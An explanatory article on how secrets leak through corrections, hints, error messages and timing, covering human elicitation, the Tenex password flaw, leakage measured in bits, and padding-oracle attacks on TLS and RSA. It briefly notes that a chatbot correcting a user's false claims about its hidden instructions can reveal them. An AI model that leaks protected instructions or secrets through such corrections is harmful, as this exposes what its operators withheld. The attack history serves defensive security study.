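# Protected information leaking through corrections, hints and error feedback

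## How can correcting a mistake give away a secret?

Many systems have to respond to mistakes about things they should not disclose. A login page rejects a wrong password, a tutoring program marks a wrong answer, and a chatbot may correct a user who misstates its hidden instructions. In each case the system compares what the person entered with protected information, which is information the system holds or can work out but should withhold from that person, such as the password, the answer key or the instructions. Because the reply depends on the result of the comparison, anyone who sees it learns something about the protected information, even if the reply never states it. Leakage is how much a reply improves the asker's knowledge of the protected information.

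The leakage is usually trivial. A stranger who types one wrong password learns only that it is wrong. Leakage becomes a problem when the replies are more detailed or when someone can collect many of them. A system that gave the same reply whatever the truth is would leak nothing, but it would be useless to the people it should help, like a keypad that rejects every code.

### Verdicts, hints, corrections and refusals

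Suppose a person is trying to guess a four-digit code. There are 10,000 possibilities, from 0000 to 9999. The code is 4871, and the person tries 4821.

The useful reply that reveals the least is a verdict of just "right" or "wrong". If someone guesses 4821 for a four-digit code, "wrong" rules out that guess and leaves 9,999 codes. Someone with only verdicts who tries the codes one by one needs about 5,000 tries on average.

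A hint narrows the possibilities without stating the protected information, and even one that sounds harmless can narrow them a lot. "Too low" leaves 5,178 possible four-digit codes. "Three of your digits are right and in the right place" leaves only 36, because any one of the four digits could be wrong and each has nine alternatives.

A correction replaces the mistaken part of the attempt with the right content, as in "the third digit is 7, not 2." That sentence alone fixes one digit and leaves 1,000 possible codes. But if the guesser has good reason to think that a helpful system would also have corrected any other wrong digits, they can infer from its silence that the 4, the 8 and the 1 are right, which gives them the whole code.

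The system can also refuse to answer, with or without giving a reason. If it refuses every guess in the same words, all 10,000 codes remain possible, but if it refuses only when a guess is close, the refusal works as a hint.

These labels describe the form of a reply and don't rank replies by how much they leak. A verdict on each digit separately is still only "right" or "wrong", yet it brings the average number of tries down from about 5,000 to about 22, because the guesser can settle one digit before moving on to the next. (Information theory measures leakage on a common scale, in bits, which makes such comparisons exact.)

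In security, an oracle is a system that answers an attacker's chosen questions in a way that depends on a secret. The keypad becomes an oracle, without any change to the device, when someone uses it to learn the code rather than to open the door.

An oracle is most useful to someone who questions it adaptively, choosing each question based on the replies so far. If a keypad with a four-digit code shows "too high" or "too low" after each wrong guess, someone who always tries the middle of the remaining range will find the code in at most 14 tries. If the same person had to choose all 14 guesses in advance, the replies would usually only place the code in one of 15 ranges, and evenly spaced guesses would leave more than 600 codes in each range.

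A side channel leaks a secret through something that designers never intended to carry it, such as timing or the kind of error. Imagine a keypad that flashes the same red light for every wrong code, but checks the digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong one. If the correct code starts with 4, the keypad will take slightly longer to reject 4821 than 9999. The designer believes the keypad reveals only whether a code is correct, but a person with a precise enough clock also gets a hint about the correct digits.

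### Making a mistake on purpose

People use the same principle on each other, and security agencies warn their staff about it. In a brochure, the FBI (2015) describes elicitation as conversation with the hidden purpose of collecting information that is not readily available. The brochure lists "a tendency to correct others" among the habits that a skilled elicitor can exploit. One technique it describes is to say something false on purpose and hope that the listener will correct it with true information. In the example given, someone remarks that everybody knows a certain process won't work. An engineer who knows that it does work may find it hard not to correct them.

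Another technique in the brochure, bracketing, is meant to draw out a hint. The elicitor guesses that rates will rise to somewhere between five and 15 dollars, and the listener offers that it will probably be around seven. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which takes reports of suspicious contacts from companies that do classified work, gives another version in a later guide, *Elicitation* (2021). The elicitor asks whether a system's range is between 10 and 15 kilometers and hears "a little more than that". The elicitor can then adjust the bracket for the next target, which spreads adaptive questioning over several people who each hear only one question.

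Such guidance shows that the agencies take the technique seriously, but it doesn't measure how well the technique works. The nearest experimental evidence concerns the methods of Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator of the Second World War who talked with prisoners in a friendly way and let them believe he already knew most of the story. One tactic psychologists have drawn from his practice is to present claims for a person to confirm or deny instead of asking questions. The idea is that agreeing with a claim feels much less like giving something away than answering a question does.

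In *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz (2014) had 90 people play an informant in a phone interview and told them to reveal neither too little nor too much. The interviewers used either open and direct questions or one of two versions of the Scharff technique, which differed only in whether the interviewer's claims invited the informant to confirm or deny them. The Scharff interviews drew out more new information. Participants in those interviews underestimated how much new information they had revealed, while those asked direct questions overestimated it. This suggests that even a careful person may not notice a leak as it happens.

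Whether false claims work better than true ones is much less clear. In *On Eliciting Intelligence from Human Sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2014) ran a similar experiment with 119 participants and found that correct claims alone drew out more new information than a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. But in *Eliciting Human Intelligence with the Scharff technique*, a student thesis with 307 participants, Webbink (2020) found that the technique drew out more information overall than direct questions only when the claims were mixed. For one specific piece of information, it did better than direct questions only when the claim about that piece was correct.

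The four kinds of reply suggest why a false claim might reveal less than the interviewer hopes. A plain "no" gives the interviewer little information unless only two possibilities were left. The tactic in the FBI brochure works when the listener follows the "no" with a correction, which a guarded person may not do.

Luke (2020) pooled experiments on the Scharff technique in *A meta-analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* and concluded that it elicits more new information and leads people to underestimate what they have revealed. This result reflects the whole technique, including the friendly manner and the show of prior knowledge, so we can't tell from it how much the claims contribute. The participants in the experiments above were also playing a role and had much less to lose than a real informant.

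### The Tenex password flaw

A computer's error reports can give away secrets, just as a person's corrections can. A classic example comes from Tenex, a multi-user operating system of the 1970s. Lampson (1983) used this example in *Hints for Computer System Design* to show how several reasonable features can together have an effect nobody intended.

A Tenex program could request access to another user's directory by supplying the directory's password. The system compared the supplied password with the real one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. It then waited three seconds before reporting a bad password, to slow down guessing. In theory, this response revealed only whether the whole password was correct.

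The leak came from the way Tenex handled memory, which it divided into blocks called pages. Some pages belonged to the program and others were unassigned. Tenex reported an error to the program when any code acting on its behalf, including the operating system's own, accessed an unassigned page. To try a password, the program gave the system the password's location in the program's memory instead of a copy.

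An attacker could place a password guess in memory so that its first character was the last item on an assigned page, with an unassigned page right after it. If the first character was wrong, the comparison stopped there and the system reported a bad password. If it was right, the system tried to read the second character from the unassigned page and reported a memory error. The attacker could therefore tell from the type of error whether the first character was right. After finding it, the attacker could move the guess along by one place to find the second character the same way, and so on to the end.

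Tenex allowed 128 different characters, so a password of $n$ characters had $128^n$ possibilities. A guesser who learns only whether the whole password is right needs about $128^n/2$ tries on average. A guesser who learns whether each character is right needs an average of about 64 tries per position, or $64n$ in total. For an eight-character password, this reduces the average from about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ tries to 512. With the three-second delay, the search would take less than half an hour instead of more than three billion years.

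Making the password longer hardly helps either. Each extra character multiplies the work of the first search by 128 but adds only 64 tries to the second.

Lampson called the bug obscure and amusing, and said the designers missed it because the interface was complex. The password check and the rule for reporting memory errors each look fine alone. The leak appears only when a program uses the two together.

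The pattern also appears outside operating systems. Matt Blaze (2003), who had worked out an attack on the master keys of mechanical locks, discussed it on a cryptography mailing list after researchers announced a new attack on encrypted web connections. Blaze quoted a fellow researcher, Steven Bellovin, who had noticed that both attacks guess one position at a time and use the system's response to check each guess, so the work grows linearly with the length of the secret rather than exponentially. Blaze replied that both attacks resembled the Tenex attack more than they differed from it.

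Flaws of this kind still occur. In October 2025, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59425* (2025) was added to a public catalog of software flaws. It describes a flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for running large language models. vLLM checked API keys, the passwords that let other software use a model, with a comparison that took longer the more characters were correct. By timing many attempts and analyzing the results statistically, an attacker could tell when the next character was right. The developers have since fixed the flaw, and the entry listed no known exploitation. Timing is a noisier signal than a memory error, so the attack is slower, but the attacker can still guess the key one character at a time.

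### Other ways to lose a secret

Secrets can also leak in two other ways that are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, someone tricks the holder into stating the secret outright. The FBI brochure gives the example of a ruse interview, in which a caller poses as a headhunter and asks about the target's recent projects, and the target tells them. The reply contains the protected information in plain words, so a supervisor or an automatic check could in principle find it. In the second, the attacker infers the secret from replies that never state it. A record of the Tenex attack would contain several hundred error reports, but none of the system's replies would include the password. A correction falls between the two because it states part of the truth openly, but in response to a mistake rather than a request.

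The second is theft or exposure of the stored data. Openwall, a computer security project, recounts an incident on CTSS, a time-sharing system of the 1960s. One afternoon, everyone who logged in saw the entire password file in place of the message of the day, without having to guess or ask anything, because two temporary files had collided. The usual defense is to store passwords only in encrypted form, so that a copy of the file is of little use. *Password Security*, by Morris and Thompson, describes this method for the Unix operating system. Encrypting the file doesn't prevent leaks through the login program, which still has to report whether a guess is right.

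### Why honest askers make this hard

Nearly everyone who enters a wrong password is the account's owner and has mistyped the right one. Most students who submit a wrong answer want to know what went wrong. If a system refused every mistake without explanation, it would mostly be denying help to legitimate users.

DCSA warns that people with security clearances regularly receive requests to review academic papers. Many of these requests are harmless, but some are meant to get the reviewer to draw on classified work while correcting the paper. Reviewers often can't tell the two apart from the request itself, and one who refused them all would let down many ordinary researchers.

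The number of attempts sometimes distinguishes an attacker from an honest asker. The Tenex delay relied on this difference, because waiting three seconds is a small nuisance to someone who has mistyped a password once but an impossible burden on someone with quadrillions of guesses to make. A query budget, which limits how many replies one asker may receive, relies on the same difference, and a strict one would have made the 512-try attack much harder. A budget offers no protection when a single correction contains the answer, because an attacker then needs to make only one mistake, just as an honest person might.

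## How much can each reply reveal?

A query budget protects a secret only if it runs out before the replies together reveal the secret. Choosing a budget therefore requires estimating how much each reply reveals, which information theory measures in bits.

### Bits and entropy

Suppose one player thinks of a whole number from 0 to 63 and another has to find it by asking yes/no questions. A good first question splits the 64 numbers into equal halves, so either answer leaves 32. The second answer leaves 16, and the sixth leaves one. Sutera (2019), in *Information theory and coding*, lists six questions for this game.

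A bit is the information in an answer that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Finding one number among 64 takes 6 bits because $2^6 = 64$. Finding one among $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, where $\log_2 N$ is the exponent $x$ for which $2^x = N$. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so finding it takes about 13.3 bits.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) credited the word "bit", short for "binary digit", to J. W. Tukey. One of his reasons for measuring information with a logarithm was that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, even though the number of possible patterns is squared. Bits from successive replies also add up, even though each reply divides the number of possibilities.

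Measuring the keypad replies from the previous section in bits makes them comparable. On its own, the correction to the third digit cut the possible codes from 10,000 to 1,000, so it carried 3.3 bits. "Too low" carried 0.95 bits, and "three of your digits are right and in the right place" carried 8.1, more than twice as much as the correction. "Wrong" carried only 0.00014 bits.

"Right" would have carried all 13.3 bits, but the chance of hearing it was 1 in 10,000. To judge a question before the reply comes, we can average the bits in each possible reply, weighted by how likely that reply is. This average is the entropy of the reply:

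$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th reply. For a verdict on a four-digit code, the entropy is about 0.0015 bits.

The same formula measures how uncertain someone is about a secret. DeDeo's *Information Theory* uses a guessing game in which the answer is a car half the time, a bird a quarter of the time and a tree a quarter of the time. A player who asks about the car first needs one question half the time and two otherwise. The average is 1.5 questions, which matches the entropy of 1.5 bits.

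### Counting the possible replies

If each reply has $r$ possible values, $k$ replies can divide the secrets into at most $r^k$ groups. The asker can't distinguish between secrets that produce the same series of replies, so to be sure of finding any one of $N$ secrets, $r^k$ must be at least $N$. Each reply carries at most $\log_2 r$ bits on average. These limits hold even if the asker chooses each question based on earlier replies, because there are still only $r^k$ possible series.

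The board game Mastermind, which consists entirely of guesses and hints, shows how close a real asker can get. One player hides a row of four pegs, each in one of six colors, with repeats allowed, so there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ possible codes, or 10.3 bits. After each guess, the code-maker gives a black peg for every peg of the right color in the right place, and a white peg for every further peg of a right color in the wrong place.

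Ville (2013) explains in *An Optimal Mastermind (4,7) Strategy and More Results in the Expected Case* that a guess can receive 14 different replies. Up to four black and white pegs can combine in 15 ways, but three black and one white is impossible, because when three pegs are in the right place, the only place left for the fourth is its own. A reply therefore carries at most $\log_2 14$, or about 3.8 bits. Two replies can distinguish at most 196 codes and three at most 2,744, so identifying any of the game's 2,401 codes takes at least three.

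Knuth (1976), in *The Computer as Master Mind*, proved that five guesses always suffice. The player knows the code after at most four replies and uses the last guess to state it. No strategy can guarantee a win in fewer than five guesses, so the player may need one reply more than the counting bound.

The bound is out of reach partly because some replies are much more likely than others. Rhodes (2019), in *Search Algorithms for Mastermind*, lists how many codes each reply leaves after various opening guesses. Knuth's strategy opens with 1122, where each number stands for a color. Three of the replies to that guess leave 256 codes each, while two others leave just one each. On average, a reply to 1122 reveals 2.9 bits. A reply to 1111 reveals an average of 1.5 bits, because that guess can produce only five different replies.

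Knuth's sample game shows the bits adding up to 10.3:

| Guess | Reply | Codes left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1122 | 1 black | 256 | 2.3 |
| 1344 | 1 white | 44 | 2.5 |
| 3526 | 1 black, 2 white | 7 | 2.7 |
| 1462 | 1 black, 1 white | 1 | 2.8 |

The fourth guess, 1462, could not have been the code, because it contradicts the first reply. Knuth deliberately chose a wrong guess because the reply would identify the code from the seven that remained, which no guess from among those seven could guarantee.

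If the code-maker said only "right" or "wrong", the player could do no better than try the codes one by one. Ville's formula for such a search gives an average of $(1{,}296 + 1)/2 = 648.5$ guesses, and Rhodes got 639.9 in 5,000 simulated games. With the full hints, the best strategy averages 4.34 guesses. Eleven right-or-wrong verdicts have enough possible combinations to distinguish all the codes, since $2^{11}$ is more than 1,296, but the first verdict is almost certain to be "wrong" and so carries only 0.009 bits on average. A full correction names the code, so it has 1,296 possible values and reveals all 10.3 bits at once.

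For the bound to hold, $r$ must count every reply the asker can tell apart. Tenex's designers intended two replies to a password, accepted or rejected, and the memory error added a third. This third reply raises the upper limit from 1 bit to 1.6 bits, but it increases the actual leakage far more. For a random eight-character password, the first accept-or-reject reply reveals about $8 \times 10^{-16}$ bits on average, while the first guess at a single character, using the memory error, reveals about 0.07 bits.

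### The chance of guessing in one try

The average number of bits revealed can also be misleading. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows this with two small programs, and *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) works through them for a secret of 64 random binary digits. The first program reveals the whole secret if the secret's last three digits are all zero, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise, it reveals only that they are not all zero. The second program always reveals only the last nine digits.

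The first program leaks slightly less on average than the second, about 8.2 bits compared with 9, but its output makes the secret much easier to guess in one try. The chance of guessing correctly is more than 1 in 8 after seeing the first program's output and about 1 in 36 quadrillion after seeing the second's.

Shannon's average suits a line that carries a great many messages. An attacker may get only a few replies, and one lucky reply may be enough. Smith therefore proposed measuring leakage by the chance of guessing the secret in one try. If $V$ is that chance before the reply and $V'$ is the average chance after it, the min-entropy leakage is

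$$\log_2 \frac{V'}{V}$$

On this measure the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second still leaks 9.

Suppose all $N$ secrets are equally likely and the secret fully determines the reply. If a reply is consistent with $n$ secrets, the chance of getting that reply is $n/N$, and the chance of then guessing the right secret is $1/n$. The product is $1/N$ whatever $n$ is, so with $r$ possible replies, the total chance of guessing correctly is $r/N$.

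One Mastermind reply can therefore raise the chance of guessing the code from 1/1,296 to at most 14/1,296. An opening guess of 1234 reaches that limit, but 1122 reaches only 13/1,296 because one of the 14 replies can't occur. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes measuring such a change as either a ratio or a difference. Here the ratio is 14, but the difference is only about one percentage point.

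Min-entropy leakage also fails to distinguish some questions that reveal different amounts when repeated. Smith pointed out that a password check and the question "is it higher than this?" both score 1 bit, because each has two possible replies. Yet $k$ password checks can sort the secrets into at most $k+1$ groups, while $k$ well-chosen comparisons can sort them into as many as $2^k$. For a four-digit code, ten password checks raise the average chance that the next guess is right to 11 in 10,000, while ten comparisons raise it to 1,024 in 10,000.

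Smith also described a program that always reveals everything except the last three binary digits, which leaves eight possibilities. It scores almost the same as the program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight. An attacker with eight guesses would prefer the first program. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, the second might be more useful, because the attacker would know when it had revealed the secret and could wait until then to guess. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information* (2011) argued in reply to Smith's original comparison that either program can be the worse one, depending on how likely each secret is and how many guesses the attacker gets. A measure of leakage therefore needs an explicit account of what the attacker can do.

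### What changes the sum

Most of these figures assume that all secrets are equally likely, but people don't choose codes at random. Suppose half of all users pick 1234 and the rest choose evenly among the other 9,999 codes. The entropy is still 7.6 bits, although a single guess succeeds half the time.

An attacker's prior beliefs can also be wrong. If an attacker is 99% sure that the code is 1234 and hears "wrong", their uncertainty jumps from about 0.2 bits to 13.3. A measure based on uncertainty would treat this as a loss of information, even though the attacker has dropped a false belief. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider proposed measuring the accuracy of the attacker's beliefs instead.

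Adaptive questioning matters most when the system restricts what people can ask. In the game with 64 numbers, the player can ask for each of the number's six binary digits, and so could write down all six questions beforehand. Denker (2007) says in *Twenty Questions* that an expert at that game can also write down all 20 questions beforehand. A keypad that responds only with "too high" or "too low" doesn't allow such questions, so adaptive guessing helps much more there. Köpf and Basin modeled adaptive attackers and expressed their remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of interactions, which is useful for setting a query budget.

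Noise reduces what a reply carries. If a yes/no reply is wrong at random one time in ten, it carries at most 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the asker needs nearly twice as many replies at best. Repeating a measurement can average out the errors, as in the vLLM timing attack, but it doesn't help if the system always gives the same noisy answer to the same question. (Deliberate noise is also the basis of differential privacy, a way of limiting what published answers reveal about any one person's record.)

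Limiting each person's replies doesn't limit what a group can learn, because its members can pool them. On the keypad that shows "too high" or "too low", three tries are rarely enough for one person. If five people with three tries each share every reply as they go, they have 15 tries, one more than they need to be sure of finding the code. Pooling helps much less if the keypad shows only whether a guess is right. Smith noted that $m$ guesses are at most $m$ times as likely to succeed as the best single guess, so 100 people with three tries each would have at most a 3% chance of finding a random four-digit code.

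Free text makes the counting bound almost useless. Shannon calculated that each symbol from a 32-symbol teletype alphabet can carry 5 bits. A 100-symbol reply could therefore carry up to 500 bits, though three symbols are enough for a four-digit code. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the reply states the secret. The actual leak is determined by how much the text depends on the secret, rather than by its length. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimated this dependence for language models. They found that the number of queries an attacker needed was inversely proportional to the bits leaked per reply, and that adaptive attackers came close to the theoretical minimum.

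### Bits are not harm

Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", which works for a telephone line that has to carry any message equally well. Someone protecting information has to consider meaning too, because nine bits about a patient's diagnosis could do serious harm, while nine digits of a random 64-digit binary key are of little use to a thief.

One response is to score what the attacker gains. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) sets out a measure of this kind, g-leakage, which replaces the chance of guessing the whole secret with the attacker's expected gain. An analyst could, for example, give partial credit for finding half of a password. (Other measures count only the knowledge that the asker was not supposed to gain.)

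The counting bound still holds after this change. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes a result known as the "miracle" theorem, which implies that a reply with $r$ possible values can multiply the attacker's expected gain by at most $r$, however gains are scored. But someone still has to choose the scores, and multiplying a serious risk by even a small factor can be unacceptable.

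The number of bits a reply reveals is the worst guide to harm when the secret is a yes or no, such as whether a company has accepted a takeover bid. Such a secret contains at most one bit, so even a reply that only marks a guess as right or wrong reveals all of it.

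## How did error messages break encryption?

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message should learn nothing from it without the key. But the receiving computer has the key, so it decrypts whatever arrives and reacts if the result is malformed. From the late 1990s on, researchers showed that an eavesdropper could use this reaction as an oracle. By sending altered copies of the message and watching which ones the receiver rejected, the eavesdropper could recover the text without the key.

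### Padding and the padding check

Many ciphers encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size, such as 8 bytes, where each byte has one of 256 values. Few messages fill their last block exactly, so the sender adds filler, called padding. Under one common rule, the value of each padding byte is the total number of padding bytes. A 13-byte message needs three more bytes to fill two blocks, so the sender adds three bytes with the value 3.

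After decrypting, the receiver reads the last byte to find out how much padding to remove. If that byte is 3 but the two before it are not both 3, the message is damaged or someone has tampered with it. Reporting the error lets an honest sender send the message again.

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that this check can be enough to decrypt a message. The attack applies to cipher block chaining (CBC), a widely used way of encrypting messages longer than one block. In CBC, the receiver combines each decrypted block with the encrypted block before it. Anyone who changes a byte in one encrypted block therefore changes the matching byte of the next block's text in a predictable way, even without reading that text.

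To learn the last byte of a block, the attacker tries different changes to it until the receiver accepts the padding. Acceptance nearly always means that the last byte has become 1, the shortest valid padding. The attacker knows which change produced the 1 and can use it to calculate the original byte. The attacker then uses the same method to recover the rest of the block, one byte at a time from right to left.

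Finding each byte takes 128 tries on average, half of the 256 possible values. An 8-byte block therefore takes $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ queries, while guessing the whole block at once would take about $9 \times 10^{18}$. The attack needs far fewer queries because it finds one byte at a time, as in the Tenex flaw. The block contains 64 bits, so each of the 1,024 replies about the padding reveals an average of one-sixteenth of a bit.

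### What happened after an error

The attack needs many verdicts on messages encrypted with the same key. Vaudenay compared how several protocols of the time handled bad padding:

| Protocol | Reaction to bad padding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| WTLS (early mobile internet) | Sent an unencrypted warning and usually kept the session open | The full attack was possible, unless the software limited errors |
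| TLS 1.0 (web connections) | Sent an error and ended the session | The first wrong try ended the attack |
| IPsec (network traffic) | Discarded the message and made a log entry | The attack was possible if someone could detect the lack of a response |
| SSH2 (remote login) | Checked for tampering first, if that option was on | The option blocked the attack; without it, one byte per block leaked |

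WTLS kept sessions open because starting a new one took a lot of computation, and phones of the time had little computing power. Phone networks usually added their own encryption, which an attacker would have had to get past first.

TLS in effect allowed an attacker only one wrong guess per session, because a wrong guess ended the session and the next one used a different key. The attacker had a 1 in 256 chance of finding the last byte of a block and a 1 in 65,536 chance of finding the last two. The limit protects a password less if a program sends it in every session, because the attacker gets a new try each time.

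TLS 1.0 also had a defense against tampering, but it came too late. The sender attached a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key, before adding the padding, so the receiver had to check and remove the padding before it could check the tag. Bad padding and a bad tag produced different errors. The older SSL 3.0 used the same error for both, but Vaudenay thought it debatable whether an attacker could still tell them apart.

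Changing the padding rule didn't solve the problem either. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, Black and Urtubia (2002) examined eight rules and found that six leaked information about the text. Under one of the six, only a block of all zeros is invalid, so an attacker has to guess the whole block correctly to trigger an error. That is hopeless for random text, but if the attacker suspects that the block holds one of a few standard greetings or file headers, the error confirms which one it is. Under the two rules that didn't leak, no padding is invalid, so the receiver has no padding error to report.

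### A million questions about one message

Error messages had already broken a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Web browsers used one such system, RSA, to send a server a random secret, from which both sides computed their session keys. The browser put the secret in a padded block in a format called PKCS #1. The block had to start with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero and the data.

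Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, showed that an attacker can decrypt an intercepted message if the server reveals only whether a block has the right format. RSA treats the message as a number $m$ and encrypts it as $c = m^e \bmod n$, where $e$ and $n$ are public. For any number $s$,

$$c \cdot s^e \equiv (ms)^e \pmod n$$

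This means an attacker can multiply the hidden message $m$ by $s$ without knowing $m$. If the server accepts the result, the attacker learns that the product starts with 0 and 2, which places it in a narrow range and rules out most values of $m$. The attacker chooses each new multiplier based on the server's earlier responses until only one value of $m$ is left.

A server with a typical key accepts only about one random block in 360,000. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs roughly one million queries for a 1,024-bit key, nearly all of them to find the first three accepted messages. After that, the attacker can choose messages that are much more likely to be accepted, and the rest of the search takes only about 11,000 queries. In tests on a simulated server, the attack took between 300,000 and two million queries.

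The attack is slow because a "yes" is rare. Most RSA keys are a multiple of eight bits long. With certain other lengths, far more blocks pass the check by chance. Each verdict is then less predictable and so gives the attacker more information, and the attack needs only about 8,000 queries.

Closing the connection after an error didn't stop this attack. The server used the same private key for every connection, so the attacker could send each query over a new connection.

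Later attacks needed far fewer queries. *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) notes that Bardou and colleagues needed as few as 3,800 to decrypt a 1,024-bit message. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, so recovering a random block of that size takes about a thousand replies even in the best case. Manger's 2001 attack comes close to this limit, at about one query per bit of the key. It works against OAEP, the padding format that replaced PKCS #1's original one to stop Bleichenbacher's attack. OAEP includes an integrity check, but some software revealed whether an error had occurred before or during that check.

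### Identical messages, different behavior

Bleichenbacher's paper includes a small survey by Hal Finney of how three SSL servers handled malformed messages. One checked only the padding format. Another also checked the length and version number but sent different alerts for different faults, so the attack still worked. The third made all these checks and sent the same alert whichever one failed.

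The designers of TLS tried to make every server behave like the third. They kept the vulnerable format but told servers to hide the result of the check. Under TLS 1.2, from 2008, a server that finds bad padding must send no alert, replace the secret with a random one and carry on. The connection fails a moment later because the attacker doesn't know the secret and can't complete the next step. An altered message with valid padding fails the same way, since the attacker doesn't know what secret it contains either, so the two cases look identical if the server does everything correctly.

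Nineteen years after Bleichenbacher's paper, Böck, Somorovsky and Young tested websites for *The ROBOT Attack* and still found vulnerable servers on 27 of the 100 most popular domains, including Facebook and PayPal. As proof, they signed a message with Facebook's private key, without learning the key itself. The original attack relied on different error alerts, but these servers might leak information through a timeout, a reset connection or an alert that arrived twice. Some did so only when the researchers left out the later messages of the opening exchange.

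Böck and colleagues described their changes to the original attack as minor and called the official countermeasures "incredibly complex". They also noted that a server with no flaw of its own can be vulnerable if it shares a key with a faulty one, because an attacker can send queries to the faulty server and use its replies to decrypt messages sent to the other.

Timing can reveal whether the padding was valid even when the error messages and the connection behave identically. Bleichenbacher had foreseen that a server that verifies a signature only after the padding passes will take longer to reject a message with good padding. Meyer, Somorovsky and colleagues (2014) carried out the first published timing attacks of this type on TLS, using differences of 1 to 23 microseconds. Against one Java library, an attack through error messages took 12 hours and an attack through timing took 19.5 hours.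 The timing attack made fewer oracle queries, but noisy measurements can mean that an attacker has to send many requests to get one reliable answer.

In work published in 2023, Kario retested common software with better statistical methods. In one Python library, an operation that took 155 microseconds differed by about 0.6 microseconds between messages with good and bad padding. Kario used this difference to decrypt a message on an ordinary laptop in about nine hours, with 163,000 queries. In another Python library the difference was larger, and the attack took less than four hours. Both libraries converted a padding failure into a Python error, which took a different amount of time from returning a result.

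Other leaks had less obvious causes. The one in GnuTLS, an encryption library, probably came from a line of code that logged information for developers. After removing it, Kario found no difference in timing over 34 million connections for each type of test message. In OpenSSL, which a large share of internet software relies on, the leak came from the arithmetic code rather than error handling. That code dropped leading zeros from numbers, so the size of the decrypted number changed how long the next step took, by less than 30 nanoseconds.

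Developers had often dismissed gaps this small. The TLS 1.2 standard acknowledged that its defense for CBC padding left a small timing difference and said that nobody believed it was large enough to exploit, but researchers later exploited it. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack*, a web page about Kario's findings, attributes such judgments to flawed testing and reports that the new methods could detect differences of a few processor cycles across a network several kilometers long. A smaller gap mainly means that the attacker needs more measurements. Under the best conditions for an attacker, with a computer on the same network switch as the server, attacking a vulnerable version of OpenSSL would take a few days. Red Hat had no reason to think that anyone had used the attack before it was published.

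Giving two errors the same text therefore protects the secret only if nothing else distinguishes them, and it is hard to be sure you have found every difference. Red Hat's list of affected software includes three successive flaws in GnuTLS, the third caused by an incomplete fix for the second. Red Hat added flaws in Ruby and Java to the list in 2025. It says most of the affected applications built on OpenSSL received workarounds rather than complete fixes.

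### Checking for tampering first

A more reliable repair is to make the receiver's verdict useless to an attacker. Vaudenay recommended that the sender pad the message before authenticating and encrypting it. The receiver checks for tampering before looking at the padding. An attacker without the secret key can't make a valid tag for an altered message, so the receiver rejects every altered message at the first check, whatever text it contains. The attacker can predict this rejection and so learns nothing from it.

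Vaudenay had at first thought this was overkill and considered simpler repairs. Applying CBC twice left the system open to a similar attack. A different way of chaining the blocks had a proof of security, but the proof assumed that attackers never learned whether the padding was valid. An attacker who did learn this could even recover part of the key. He also considered adding a checksum that needed no key, but David Wagner found a way to use the receiver's reactions to test guesses about the text.

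Black and Urtubia argued that the underlying weakness was the attacker's ability to alter an encrypted message with predictable effects on the decrypted text, rather than any padding rule. They expected new side channels to keep appearing as long as attackers could do this. Encryption that also detects tampering, known as authenticated encryption, removes that ability.

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped both CBC padding and the RSA key exchange. This appears to have caused honest users little trouble. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, told Böck and colleagues that only about 1% of its connections still used RSA encryption. Some users had more trouble, such as owners of a discontinued line of Cisco devices that supported no other method.

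### A random-looking key instead of an error

A message authentication code requires a secret that both sides already share. Two computers that are still agreeing on their first key don't have such a secret, so they need another way to detect tampering.

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) sets out ML-KEM, a method for this situation. The US standards agency chose it to replace older key exchanges that a large quantum computer could break. The sender picks a random value $m$ and puts it through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a repeatable way. The hash produces both the shared key and the random numbers needed to encrypt $m$, so anyone who knows $m$ and the public key can repeat the encryption exactly.

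The receiver uses this to check the sender's work. It decrypts the incoming message $c$ to get a value $m'$, then encrypts $m'$ again by the same procedure to get $c'$. If $c'$ differs from $c$, the sender didn't follow the procedure or someone altered the message on the way. Instead of reporting an error, the receiver produces a different key:

$$K = \begin{cases} \text{the key computed from } m' & \text{if } c' = c \\ \text{a hash of } z \text{ and } c & \text{if } c' \neq c \end{cases}$$

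Here $z$ is a random value stored with the receiver's private key. An attacker who doesn't know $z$ can't tell the replacement from a real key. The same bad message always gives the same replacement, so sending it twice reveals nothing. Cryptographers call this implicit rejection, whereas in explicit rejection the receiver returns an error. NIST requires software never to output the result of the comparison in any form and to destroy it before finishing.

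The connection will still fail soon afterwards because the two sides have different keys, and the attacker can see this, but the failure doesn't bring back the old problem. With RSA, a visible failure was dangerous because a few altered messages passed the format check, and which ones passed depended on the hidden text. In ML-KEM, practically no altered message passes. Even if one decrypts to the original $m$, encrypting $m$ again produces the original message, not the altered one. Quynh (2025), in *ML-KEM failures*, a discussion on the TLS mailing list, similarly explained that an attacker who sends invalid messages learns nothing about the private key, because the resulting keys are unrelated to it.

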